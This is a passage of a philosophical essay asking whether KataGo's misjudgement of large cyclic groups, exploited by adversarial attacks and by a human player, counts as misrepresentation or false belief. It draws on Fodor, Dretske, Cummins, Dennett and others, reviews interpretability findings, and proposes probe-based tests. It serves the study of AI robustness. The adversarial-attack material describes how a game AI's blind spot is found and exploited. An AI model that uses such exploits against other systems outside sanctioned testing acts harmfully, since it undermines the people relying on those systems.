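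A third idea is that a state's content depends only on what causes it under normal conditions. If large loops count as abnormal, the state could mean "alive" and be false of a ring. Fodor thinks this works only when a device is for something. A voltmeter with corroded terminals may read zero when there is a voltage, and the reading is false because the device is for measuring voltage. The width of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both body temperature and air temperature, but nothing determines which of these the coin represents and which is a background condition. On this view, whether the count state can be false of a ring depends on whether training gave it a function.

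### Training as a learning period

Dretske's first solution was to fix content during a *learning period*. While someone is learning a concept, a teacher makes sure that the new state occurs only in the right situations. Later, other things may trigger the state, but its content stays the same, so the state can be false.

Fodor objects that no clear line separates learning a concept from using it. This isn't a problem for the version of KataGo that the adversary attacked, because its weights had stopped changing. He also objects that the solution doesn't cover innate states, but KataGo's network started from random weights.

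His main objection does apply. If $T$ triggers the state after training, it would presumably have triggered it during training too, had it occurred. Training therefore linked the state to "$S$ or $T$", even though the learner never encountered $T$. The objection is even stronger for KataGo, because a few large rings probably did occur in its training games, in which case the link between the count state and living groups was imperfect from the start.

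Dretske could reply that a teacher would have corrected the learner if $T$ had triggered the state during training. Fodor rejects this reply because it makes content depend on the teacher's intentions, which already have content, and the theory was supposed to explain content without assuming any. KataGo doesn't need such a teacher because the results of its games against itself can correct it, unless both copies share the blind spot.

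Relying on the learning period can also give the wrong content. Cohen reports an example from Barry Loewer in which a child learns the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures. During learning, the word carries information about pictures of aardvarks, yet it means the animal. If safety and the number of routes went together in almost all the groups from which KataGo learned about safety, then what the state carried information about during learning won't show which of the two it represents.

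### Different signs of the same thing

In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske adopted a version of teleosemantics, on which some states have the function of indicating a condition. But functions alone don't settle what a state is about. Garson explains that, according to Dretske, an organism with only one way of detecting something, such as a bacterium that finds magnetic north with an internal magnet, has no clear capacity to misrepresent it.

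The case is different if an organism can detect the same thing in several ways. Suppose a kangaroo rat goes into the same internal state whether it sees or hears a rattlesnake. The state isn't specifically about the sight or the sound, since either can produce it. It is more plausibly about the snake, which is what the two have in common.

This suggests a test for KataGo. Once the living corner group described earlier has two eyes and White has filled its outside liberties, it has only two liberties and no loop. If the state that is active for a large group with many liberties is also active for this one, it can't simply mean "many routes". Each additional group that activates the same state while living for a different reason strengthens the case that the state represents being alive. If the state responds only to the number of routes, Dretske's account gives no clear reason to call it false.

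Someone could still propose a longer disjunction, such as "many routes or two eyes". Dretske answers that some animals can learn new signs. A rat that learns the smell of a rattlesnake adds it to the list, so no fixed list gives the meaning of the state over time. Training can similarly make KataGo respond to new signs that a group will survive. The version that plays a match has a fixed list, but on Garson's reading of Dretske, the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs learning has recruited, so a list of the current signs is not the content. The weakness of applying this to KataGo is that training could recruit a faulty sign, such as the number of routes around a loop, in the same way as a good one.

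### Which response depends on which

Fodor's own solution, which he set out most fully in 1990, compares the causes of a state. An armadillo on a dark night may make someone think "aardvark", but only because aardvarks also cause that thought and the armadillo looks like one. If aardvarks didn't cause the thought, armadillos wouldn't either. If armadillos didn't cause it, aardvarks still would. Fodor calls this *asymmetric dependence*, and the content is the cause on which the others depend. Cohen gives his conditions for a state $X$ to mean $p$:

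1. It is a law that $p$ causes $X$.
2. At least some occurrences of $X$ have $p$ as their cause.
3. If anything else causes $X$, its doing so depends asymmetrically on $p$ causing $X$.

A network that counted correctly would still respond to living groups if it stopped responding to doomed rings, so the response to living groups doesn't depend on the response to rings. It is harder to judge whether the response to rings depends on the response to living groups. If making the network ignore the number of routes stopped it from responding to living groups, it would stop responding to rings too, but this could be because both responses depend on the count.

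A hypothetical rule change can separate these possibilities. If the new rules made different groups alive, while the network's weights and the stones on the board stayed the same, the count state would still be on for groups with many routes, whether or not they were now alive. The state would still be linked to routes but no longer to life. If only the number of routes turns the state on, its link to life couldn't survive without its link to routes. Both living groups and doomed rings turn on the state because they have many routes, so under Fodor's theory the state's content is "many routes", and the state is true of the ring.

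A defender of "alive" might answer that further training under the new rules would change the network until its states matched the new facts about life. It probably would, but Fodor excludes this kind of dependence. He considers only which responses depend on which at a given time, not how the learner came to have them, so the history that favours "alive" on theories based on function is irrelevant on his.

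But the argument for "many routes" may also imply that the thought "cow" is about a retinal image rather than a cow. A cow causes the thought by producing an image on the retina, and such images would still cause the thought if cows stopped producing them. The natural reply is that no particular image is necessary, since a cow looks different from each side and one can also hear it. This reply helps "alive" only if KataGo has several ways of detecting a living group, so asymmetric dependence leads to the same test as Dretske's later account.

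Cohen notes that objections to Fodor's theory are hard to assess because it is unclear how to understand the theory's claims about what would happen if one of the laws failed. Researchers can at least test something close to those claims in a neural network, by removing the network's response to the count and checking whether it still responds to living groups.

### A correct count used as a verdict

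The proxy reading and the view that KataGo makes a false judgement may both be right. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, distinguishes a representation's *content* from its *target*, which is what the system uses it to represent on a particular occasion. He defines error as a mismatch between the two.

His example is a chess program that looks a few moves ahead. It should represent the position those moves lead to, but it represents a slightly different one, which is a stalemate, and so it rejects a move for a bad reason. The representation is accurate for the stalemate position, and the error comes from using it for the position the moves lead to.

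The count state could work the same way. Its content would be that the group has many routes, which is true of a doomed ring. If a later layer uses the state to determine whether the group needs a defensive move, the target is the group's safety, and the result is an error. In Cummins's terms, the later layer *applies* the representation to the target, and an application can have a content that no single representation in the system has. So the network could judge that the ring is safe without containing a state that means "safe".

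Cummins says that a target depends on the function of the mechanism that produces the representation. In the chess program, a variable might hold the current position, and the program's design determines what the variable is for. KataGo's developer decided what the liberty marks in the input stand for and what each head should predict, but nobody assigned functions to the middle layers. To show that safety is the target, Cummins's reply needs an account of those layers' function. Without one, the clearest target is the value head's, which is the result of the game and not the safety of the ring.

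Researchers could test whether later layers make this application. They could lower the count state for a doomed ring during a game and see whether the policy head proposes a defence and the estimated chance of winning falls. If doing the same for ordinary groups had similar effects, that would suggest that later layers treat the state as a sign of safety wherever it occurs. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on cyclic and non-cyclic groups, but a difference in activity doesn't by itself show how later layers use that activity.

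A comment on the forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposes judging a state by the predictions it leads to. Suppose a neuron fires for horses and for cows at night. If it leads someone to predict confidently that a torch will reveal a horse, and the torch reveals a cow, that person was wrong, whether the neuron means "horse" or "horse or cow at night". By this standard, the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained was wrong about who would own the stones in a ring. The error is in the network's output, and it doesn't show that an earlier state means "alive". Nearly all the groups that are "alive or a large ring" are alive, so a network whose state meant "alive or a large ring" would make the same confident prediction.

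Cummins's chapter *More about Error* also distinguishes *forced* errors, which occur when a system cannot represent the right answer, from *unforced* errors, which occur when it could have represented the answer but didn't. KataGo's false verdict on a ring looks unforced, because in Wu's minimal pairs it judges nearly the same group correctly once the loop is broken. Its outputs can therefore express that such a group is in danger, so the fault is in how it arrives at the verdict.

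Another point in the chapter is that a representation isn't accurate just because it is effective. A field mouse that often mistakes crows for hawks may survive better than one that takes longer to tell them apart, but it is still mistaken about the crows. Counting routes may likewise take little compute and help KataGo win nearly all its games, but that doesn't make the number of routes a correct count of liberties.

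### The comparison with adversarial images

A similar dispute concerns *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, although people see no important difference. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace these errors to *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the correct label well in ordinary images but that small alterations can change. In one experiment, they altered images to make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer, then used that answer as the label. For example, they labelled an image of a dog "cat" after altering it so that the classifier classified it as a cat. A new network trained on such images still did well on ordinary ones, so the patterns it had learned must have been useful for recognising real cats.

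This supports a reading much like the proxy view. The altered image contains a pattern that usually goes with cats, and the network correctly detects it. Similarly, a doomed ring does have many routes.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a feature's usefulness for prediction doesn't settle whether it is real. Some predictive features may be real but available only to "alien" kinds of perception. Others may be artefacts, like lens flare in a photograph, which can help someone work out where the light is but isn't an object in the scene. The extra liberties in KataGo's supposed count are like the flare, because they come from the counting procedure and not from empty points on the board. The routes, however, are a real feature of the position. Whether the total is an artefact therefore depends on whether it is supposed to measure liberties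 or routes, which is the original question about content.

Later work has weakened the claim that such features explain every adversarial image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test by checking whether networks can learn good representations from non-robust features alone, including when trained without labels, and concludes that these features are much less useful than natural ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images don't use non-robust features at all. It calls these *adversarial bugs*, blind spots specific to one set of weights.

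The cyclic weakness doesn't fit that description of a bug, because programs with quite different weights share it. Unlike the usual non-robust feature, which people can't perceive or make sense of, a ring of stones is visible to anyone. Tseng and colleagues found cyclic attacks with several different shapes inside the ring, and people can easily handle all of them correctly.

The correct label for an image usually depends on how people classify things, so one could argue that a network that answers "cat" is using a different but equally legitimate category. This argument doesn't work for a verdict that the ring is safe, because the rules of Go determine whether it is, though they leave open whether the count state is about safety.

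## The case against calling it a belief

Someone can accept that a number inside KataGo is wrong about the ring and still deny that KataGo believes anything about it. A thermometer can also be wrong without having beliefs. The arguments against calling the error a belief concern how much doing so would help predict KataGo's play, which concepts KataGo has, and whether it could find out that it was wrong.

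### Predicting a player from what it ought to believe

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The philosopher's usual example was a chess computer. In principle, one could predict its next move by tracing the physical processes in its circuits, but this would be hopelessly slow. A quicker method is to take the *design stance*, which means working out what the program will do if it runs as designed. When the program is too complicated for that, one can take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the computer as a rational player and asking what a good move would be, given the information it has.

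Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way. A system believes that $p$ if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes the belief that $p$. This doesn't give beliefs to everything. We can describe a lectern as a rational agent that wants to stay where it is, but we already knew it would stay put, so the description doesn't help us predict anything. Assuming that a chess computer is rational does help, because a typical position allows many legal moves but only about half a dozen sensible ones.

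By this standard, KataGo has plenty of beliefs about the board. Someone who can't follow any of the network's arithmetic can still predict that it will make a second eye when a valuable group needs one. It doesn't matter that nobody has found a state inside the network that stands for the safety of groups. Stich explains why in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), using Dennett's example of two robots that act like a woman called Mary. One robot works the way her mind does and the other produces the same actions by a different method, but Dennett ascribes Mary's beliefs to both.

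Mistakes are harder for the intentional stance to explain, because it ascribes the beliefs a system *ought* to have, given its information and goals. At move 189 of Pelrine's annotated game, KataGo's input contained every stone, and the game depended on the ring. So KataGo ought to have believed that the ring needed a move, but anyone who predicted its play on that basis would have been wrong.

In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett writes that intentional explanation can't accommodate breakdown or less than optimal design. When it fails, we have to predict behaviour from the design instead, which here means from the fact that KataGo's network misjudges large loops. For someone who knows that fact, saying "KataGo believes the ring is safe" seems to add as little as saying that the lectern wants to stay put.

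"Design" here has to mean how the trained weights work, because David Wu, KataGo's designer, never intended the network to misjudge rings. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) distinguish two versions of the design stance, one of which also requires treating the designer as an agent with beliefs and intentions. KataGo's error fits only the version without that requirement.

Dennett allows for false beliefs, but he thinks each needs a history of mostly true ones. A man might falsely believe that there is a snake on a barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one and that he is sitting less than a yard away. Wu's hypothesis could give KataGo a similar history, in which it gets the liberties next to each stone right and goes wrong only in adding them up. But these are steps in a calculation, and replacing "the network computes" with "KataGo believes" at each step doesn't improve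 any prediction.

### Wrong change at a lemonade stand

Stich thinks Dennett is wrong about how people explain each other's mistakes. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich the wrong change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. People describe each other this way all the time, and it is coherent to say that a man has a false belief about his bank balance because he miscalculated it.

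Another of Stich's examples is closer to KataGo. An astronaut sets the controls wrongly and sends the craft into a spin. He may have made a slip while working out the setting by hand, or he may have forgotten to allow for a nearby asteroid that he knew about and could even see through the window. Anyone can understand the difference between these explanations. The same distinction matters for KataGo, which may have miscounted the ring's liberties or may have failed to use correct information about the ring. Stich objects that we can't give such explanations within Dennett's theory, because an ideally rational system would never make either mistake.

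Dennett's reply, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), appeared in the same journal issue and adds detail to the story. Suppose the lemonade costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy gives back 11 cents instead of 13. If the customer points this out, the boy will probably look surprised, blush, slap his forehead, apologise and hand over two more cents. We expect the surprise because we think he believed he had given the right change, and the blush because we think he doesn't want to seem like a cheat. The intentional stance therefore works well for the behaviour surrounding the mistake.

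It works less well for the mistake itself. The boy presumably knows the price, the value of each coin and the answer to 25 − 12. If he also knew which coins he was handing over, he had everything he needed to see that the change was wrong. He must have lost track of something, but his behaviour may not show what. Dennett says in *True Believers* that in such cases there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs a person has. Explaining the slip requires studying how the boy does sums.

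Both philosophers can accept that the boy is bad at sums and that he thought the change was right. Attributing that belief to him is useful because it predicts so much else that he will do. Attributing a belief to KataGo would predict only its moves and estimates. Nobody can point out its mistake during a game, and it won't apologise or explain what it had overlooked. The case for a definite false belief is therefore weaker for KataGo than for the boy.

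Stich's own view also makes KataGo a doubtful case. He agrees that people become reluctant to ascribe beliefs when they can't imagine making the mistake themselves. He contrasts two factory workers:

- Oscar, an engineer, fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data logically implied the danger, but seeing this required a theorem that nobody had yet proved. People readily accept that he didn't know.
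- Otto has memorised the rule that a red light means he must evacuate the building. He sees the light, is paying attention, and does nothing. If he says that it just never occurred to him to order the evacuation, people will look for a hidden motive.

KataGo's mistake looks like Otto's, since any human player would see the trap. Tseng and colleagues also use human play as their standard, calling a Go program *human-robust* only if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human wouldn't. But if the network can't judge a loop correctly from the positions of the stones, its situation is more like Oscar's.

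Wu's hypothesis would also make the mistake easier to imagine, because people make a similar one when they count the guests at a round table and forget where they started. If KataGo's error is like this, Stich's test gives no special reason to deny that KataGo has a false belief.

### What a human attacker can predict

The best reply to Dennett's argument comes from Pelrine's wins over KataGo without a computer's help. To plan an attack, a human has to predict what KataGo will do over many moves, and nobody can calculate the network's outputs by hand. A human can instead assume that KataGo thinks the ring is safe. A player who thinks a group is safe won't use a move to defend it or capture the stones around it just to rescue it, but will still respond sensibly to threats elsewhere. These predictions were risky, unlike the prediction that a lectern will stay put, and they were good enough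 to win games.

Ascribing a false belief to KataGo means attributing one mistake to it and assuming that it otherwise plays rationally. An attacker needs both parts, because knowing only that the network misjudges loops isn't enough to predict where KataGo will play instead. Dennett's argument wrongly assumes that a predictor who finds a flaw in the design must give up the intentional stance.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter condition, that talk of beliefs is legitimate only when it brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He uses it to rule out thermostats. KataGo comes closer to meeting it, because the neglected rings occur in different positions, in either colour, and in several programs whose weights are quite different.

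In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that many other movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, someone could compute each of KataGo's moves from its weights without noticing what its losses have in common with Leela Zero's.

A critic can answer that the rule "KataGo doesn't defend large rings" predicts the neglect just as well without mentioning a belief. To improve on that rule, the belief has to predict something beyond neglect. One test would be to give KataGo a second, weak group near a ring that White can capture. KataGo could save the weak group by connecting it to a group that is certainly alive, or it could connect it to the ring for slightly more points. A player who thinks the ring is safe will choose the ring, but a player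 who has overlooked the ring has no reason to connect another group to it. If KataGo regularly chose the ring, but chose correctly when the loop was broken, the belief would explain more than the rule about neglect.

Even a good result wouldn't settle the belief's exact content. "The ring is alive", "the ring needs no move" and "White can't capture the ring in time" would support much the same plan of attack. Dennett would accept this. Stich's 1990 review of Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance* identifies as one of its main themes that a person's belief has no single, precise content. On this view, KataGo can have a false belief about the ring's safety even if nothing determines which of these sentences best expresses it.

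### Failing to represent loops

Another argument is that KataGo lacks the concepts it would need to hold the false belief. Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs learn easily. If they are right, KataGo may seem to lack a belief about cyclic groups rather than have a false one.

But KataGo could have no state that stands for loops and still represent a particular group as safe, because the content "this group is safe" isn't about loops. Suppose someone who has never heard of carbon monoxide goes to sleep in a room with a faulty heater. She has no beliefs about carbon monoxide, but she falsely believes that the room is safe to sleep in, and her ignorance of the gas explains why.

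The minimal pairs show that KataGo judges a group differently when the loop is closed. This doesn't disprove the claim that KataGo fails to represent loops, because a system can respond to something without representing it. For example, a cloth measuring tape that stretches when damp gives shorter readings on a wet day. Its readings depend on the damp, but they represent only length, and they are wrong because nothing in the tape corrects for the damp.

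On Wu's hypothesis, a loop affects the count in the same way. A network that doesn't represent the loop can't stop adding when a total comes back to where it started, so it will overcount. The failure to represent the loop would therefore cause the false representation of the group.

But this failure alone wouldn't produce the mistake. A program that ignored loops might not judge the group at all, or might wrongly judge it dead, as a player applying the rule of thumb about false eyes would misjudge the two-headed dragon. To make the mistake, the program must also have a method of judging groups that rates loops too favourably. Tseng and colleagues suspect that programs learn such a method through self-play. Their paper therefore describes both a missing representation and a faulty judgement, which are compatible.

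Their evidence for the missing representation is that the programs keep losing to cyclic attacks even after training on many examples. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a program could also lose if it represented the loop but didn't use that representation.

### Does KataGo have the concept of life?

A more serious worry is that KataGo may lack the concept of a living group. Someone who has the concept should be able to apply it to any group, but KataGo misjudges a whole class of them. Perhaps its judgements were never about life and only happened to be correct for ordinary shapes.

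People often have a concept and still misapply it. Many people would guess that 91 is a prime number, although it equals 7 × 13. They still mean prime by "prime", because they withdraw the guess as soon as they see the multiplication. By contrast, a child who has learned the word from the examples 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 and applies it to every odd number will get all those examples right, but probably means "odd". The two cases differ in what would lead each person to change the answer. The number of correct answers doesn't separate them, since the child may not have met 9 yet.

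In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge describes a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he is wrong about what the disease is. Burge argues that he still has the concept, partly because he will accept correction from a doctor. Beginners in Go who call a two-headed dragon dead are similar, since they usually change their minds once someone explains the shape.

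KataGo can't accept an explanation, so this defence of the man with the sore thigh isn't available for it. Unlike the child with the odd numbers, however, it has a search that can play out moves until the stones come off the board and its input no longer contains the group. Its treatment of groups is therefore connected to what defines life, which is whether the opponent can capture them. If its verdict on a ring changes when the search reaches the capture, KataGo resembles the person who sees that 91 is 7 × 13, though the resemblance is superficial if the verdict changes only because the stones on the board are now different.

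Dennett's discussion of thermostats suggests another way to decide. A thermostat has no concept of heat, and the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different devices. Dennett would therefore say only that it believes some $A$ is too $F$, not that it believes the room is too cold. Giving it more ways to detect and act on the temperature makes it harder to use for anything else, and eventually it would be reasonable to say that its states are about heat.

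KataGo is much closer to the enriched thermostat than to the simple one. It plays well around groups that live in different ways, and its judgements affect attack, defence and trades between different parts of the board. The same network would be hard to use for anything else. One could translate Go into a game with different pieces and the same structure, but that wouldn't change the conditions under which groups live and die, which are what matter here.

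This suggests that KataGo has at least a partial concept of life and misapplies it to rings. There is no sharp limit to how much error a concept can survive, as Dennett's example of a man in a bar shows. The man telephoned a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when he heard that they aren't. Dennett thinks it would take quite a story to convince us that the man had really believed rabbits were birds. KataGo's mistake is less basic, because it concerns a rare kind of group rather than life in general.

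Even if KataGo lacks the concept, it could still misrepresent the ring. Gareth Evans suggested in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people can see more shades of colour than they have concepts for. Many philosophers conclude that perception can represent things the perceiver has no concept of. A state of the network could represent a group as safe in the same way. The argument from concepts would then show that the state isn't a belief, but the state could still be false.

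### Surprise and the idea of being wrong

Donald Davidson set a much higher standard for belief. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he imagines believing that he has a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding no coin. To be surprised, he has to do more than lose that belief. He has to notice that it contrasts with what he believes now and so come to think that it was false, which means surprise requires a belief about a belief.

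Davidson claims that having any beliefs requires a general stock of them, and that nobody can have that stock without being open to surprises of this kind. He doesn't claim that every belief must lead to surprise. He concludes that a believer must have the concept of belief, including the idea that a belief can be true or false whatever the believer thinks. He argues that this idea depends on language because it comes from communicating with others about a shared world, but admits that he can't prove communication is the only way to acquire it.

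KataGo doesn't meet this standard. When its estimated chance of winning falls from 99 percent to 5 percent, the new number replaces the old one. The network's input includes the stones and recent moves but not its earlier estimates, so it can't represent that it was wrong a few moves ago. A program could easily store the estimates and report a large drop, but Davidson would presumably say that detecting a change in a number isn't the same as understanding that a judgement was false.

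The usual objection is that this standard excludes too much. Dogs and young children don't have language, yet most people think a dog can believe its owner is at the door. Someone who accepts Davidson's conclusion about dogs will easily accept it about KataGo. For everyone else, the argument gives little reason to treat KataGo's case as special. It would deny KataGo true beliefs about ordinary groups as well as a false one about the ring.

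### Errors that the system itself can detect

A weaker requirement drops the need for language but still holds that an error must be an error *for the system*. The psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard argues that a theory of representation must explain how a system could detect its own errors. On many theories, only an outside observer can tell that a frog's state is false, because the frog can't compare the state with its surroundings or with what the state has the function of indicating. Yet animals do learn from their mistakes, so they must be able to detect some errors themselves.

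Bickhard's solution is to treat representation as anticipation. A system represents its situation by being ready for certain results if it acts in a certain way. If a different result follows, the anticipation has failed, and the system can use this to guide what it does next. It doesn't need a separate view of the world to compare with its representation.

Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski, in *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* (2020), also require that a system be able to detect misrepresentation. In their account, it can do so by checking its representations against each other. Two conflicting representations can't both be right, so a mechanism that responds to the conflict can detect an error without identifying which one is false.

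An obvious objection is that a system can be wrong without being able to find out. Some people who become blind through brain damage insist that they can still see, a condition called Anton syndrome. It is natural to say that they have a false belief, even though they can't detect the error. *Evolving beliefs*, by Ryan McKay and Dennett, treats self-monitoring as a useful addition. The paper says that quick methods that use few resources produce many errors, so an animal with enough resources should have another system that checks the results and discards bad ones. On this description, the errors exist whether or not anything checks for them.

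Defenders of the requirement can answer that it applies to a system's general abilities. People with Anton syndrome can detect many other mistakes, so one undetectable error doesn't stop them from having beliefs. By the same reasoning, KataGo may meet the requirement if its search can detect and correct the network's misjudgements of ordinary groups, even if it never detects its mistake about cyclic groups.

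A falling estimate isn't enough to meet Bickhard's version in full. KataGo would have to anticipate that the ring will survive, register that White's attack has defeated this anticipation, and then act differently because of it. If White captured one of two vulnerable rings, a human player who had misjudged the first would look again at the second. The network can't do this in response to its mistake, because its weights are fixed and its input doesn't record the mistake. The search could do so only if it compared the network's evaluation of the first ring with what happened, and then adjusted how much it relied on the network's evaluation of the second.

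The requirement is easier to meet during training, because failed predictions change the weights. If the system includes the training program, it detects errors and learns from them, though not its errors about rings if both copies in self-play share the blind spot. But the victim in a match doesn't include the training program.

To meet Bielecka and Miłkowski's version, KataGo would need two states that can conflict about the ring, and a mechanism that responds when they do. Comparing the value head with the ownership head may not help, because both depend on the same earlier layers and could share the same mistake. The exact liberty marks in the input would provide a better check. Suppose the ring is down to three liberties, but the network's running total, if it keeps one, is twelve. A mechanism inside the program that compared the total with the mark, and discounted the total whenever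 they differed, would detect the error without language or an outside explanation of loops.

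## Which state is wrong, and can the system notice?

Nobody has found a running total of liberties inside KataGo, or a mechanism that checks one. The closest published evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared the network's internal activity on boards with and without a closed loop.

### The same board with and without a loop

The researchers made three minimal pairs. The first is a simple position they composed by hand, where swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones closes or breaks the loop. The second comes from a human's game against KataGo, and the edit changes the colour of one stone. The third is a slightly altered position from one of the adversary's games, and the edit moves one stone by one point. As a control, they made a fourth pair in which the loop is broken on both boards and the edit changes only the latest move.

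The edits in the three minimal pairs barely affect play. In each pair, the same groups live and die on both boards, the same player is ahead, and the best next move is the same. In the second pair the score changes by at most one point. No group gains or loses a liberty, so KataGo's input marks for groups with one, two or three liberties can't explain any difference in how it judges the two boards.

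In the first two pairs the ring is dead, and its owner has lost the game whether or not the loop is closed. Many saved versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two boards in a pair very differently. The researchers ran the network without search, so the difference must come from the network alone. An estimate that strongly favours the ring's owner on either board is wrong about who wins with correct play. In the third pair the ring is alive and its owner is winning, and the researchers don't report a large shift.

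Neither dead ring can be saved, so these pairs show the network misjudging a ring that is already lost. KataGo loses its games by missing its last chance to defend a ring, and these pairs don't show that mistake.

### Where in the network the difference appears

Each layer of the network outputs its results in *channels*. A channel holds one number, called an *activation*, for each point of the board. The attacked network has 40 blocks, which Wang and colleagues number as layers 2 to 41, and each block has 256 channels.

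The researchers first compared nine versions of the network on the closed-loop board from the human game. The attacked version was in the middle of the series, and only the last two versions had trained on cyclic positions. The versions hardly differed up to about layer 11. After that, the newest version gradually diverged from the attacked one, with an especially large gap around layers 21 and 22. When the researchers averaged the activations within each channel, both retrained versions separated from the others after layer 21. The versions without cyclic training stayed closer together, although they differed by similar amounts of ordinary training.

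At layer 26, two or three channels stood out because their activations differed across the whole board between the attacked network and the newest retrained one. In the attacked network, the same channels also differed between a closed loop and a broken one. The difference was fainter for the living ring and disappeared in the control pair.

The researchers suggest that the misjudgement arises in the later layers, perhaps around layer 21. They warn that the channels at layer 26 may not be its root cause, because the networks already differ in earlier layers.

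A late error would fit Wu's hypothesis about counting. Information can travel two points per block, so by layer 21 it can have travelled about 40 points, enough to go round a large ring. But any other judgement that depends on the whole ring would also have to come late.

It is also unclear what the channels at layer 26 represent. If they simply detected loops, they should respond about as strongly to a living ring as to a dead one, but their response to the living ring is fainter. The researchers suggest that this is because the living ring is safe even without the illusion that the loop creates, in which case the channels would represent something like safety. However, the edit to the living ring leaves a gap that a later move could close, and the researchers suspect that KataGo treats a ring with one stone missing much like a complete one. The fainter response could therefore mean only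 that this edit did less to break the loop.

The channels also change across the whole board, whereas a state about a single group would probably change mainly at that group's points. They may instead carry a general estimate of who is winning. This would explain the fainter response, since the living ring's owner is ahead on both boards, and why the sign of the activations depends on whose turn it is. If so, the channels carry a consequence of the misjudgement, and any state about the ring itself is earlier in the network. Three pairs, with no attempt to change the activations, aren't enough to decide between these readings.

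### Moves, estimates and maps

The error is easiest to see in KataGo's final choice of move, which loses a game that another move would have won. But a move can't be a false belief, because it isn't true or false.

The win estimate can be inaccurate, and it is inaccurate for the dead rings, at least as a judgement of correct play. But the estimate is about the whole game, and the ring affects it only because the ring is so large.

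The ownership map would be more specific because it predicts the owner of each point in the ring. There appears to be no published KataGo map for these positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) suggests one way to check such a map. It compares KataGo's map for a position from one of the professional Lee Sedol's games with the average final owners in 200 games that Leela Zero played out. This check would be weak for rings because Leela Zero misjudges them too, so the two programs could agree on the wrong owner. It would be better to use rings whose fate a strong player or an exact solver has already worked out.

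KataGo doesn't use the ownership output to choose its moves, but a similar representation inside the network might influence them. In a comment on a study of Leela Zero, Wu described a small network that he had trained only to predict the next move in human games. One of its internal maps looked to a Go player like a prediction of territory, although he had never trained the network on scores or results. If KataGo has a false state specifically about the ring, it could plausibly be in an internal map like this.

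### Three tests for a representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property. The part must carry *information* about the property, the network must *use* that information for its task, and the part must be able to *misrepresent* the property. The paper is about language models, but Harding intends the argument to apply to neural networks more widely.

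The tests rely on *probes*, small classifiers that learn to read a property from a network's activations. A probe that works on new examples shows that the information is there. Let $h$ be the activations for one position, $g(h)$ the probabilities that the probe gives to "safe" and "doomed", and $a$ an edit to the activations. To test for use, a researcher chooses an edit that makes the probe less certain:

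$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher chooses an edit that moves the probe's reading closer to the truth $p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, g(a(h))) < D(p \,\|\, g(h)).$$

$D$ measures how far the reading is from the truth. When the truth is "doomed", $D$ equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to "doomed". Suppose the probe gives a doomed ring a 95 percent probability of being safe before the edit and 20 percent after it. $D$ then falls from about 3.0 to 0.22. If KataGo's output also improves, the original state misrepresented the ring.

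Both edits should leave other properties unchanged, or the output might change for an unrelated reason. They should also work for every plausible probe, since nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activations.

These tests separate a false state from a missing one. If the activations carry no information about safety for any group, the network doesn't represent safety at all. If they do carry it, but the later layers read a doomed ring's activations as "safe", the network misrepresents the ring. By these standards, the evidence for KataGo is uneven:

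| State | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels at layer 26 | They vary with the loop in three pairs; no published probe for safety | Untested | Untested |
| Ownership output | Predicts final owners in ordinary games | None when KataGo chooses moves | Correcting it could not improve the move |
| Win estimate | Predicts results in ordinary games | Guides the search | Likely, but about the game and not the ring |

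The win estimate comes closest to passing all three tests. The search needs it to compare moves, and a correct estimate for a neglected ring would presumably lead to better moves. But this doesn't show that KataGo has a false state about the ring, because nobody has identified a state about the ring to test.

Other philosophical work disputes the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation doesn't need it, because representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also considers it redundant for beliefs, but adds two requirements, coherence and uniformity. Uniformity means roughly that the same representation works across different subjects. The equivalent for KataGo would be one state that covers both rings and ordinary groups, but the minimal pairs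 don't show whether it has one.

The second condition matters more here, because a probe can find information that a network never uses. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) makes this point about language models that play Go and explain their moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether a network trained on lists of Othello moves used the information that probes found. Probes could recover the board from the network's activations. When the researchers changed those activations to encode a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that board. Nobody has published an equivalent of either part of this experiment for KataGo's cyclic groups.

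### The missing experiment

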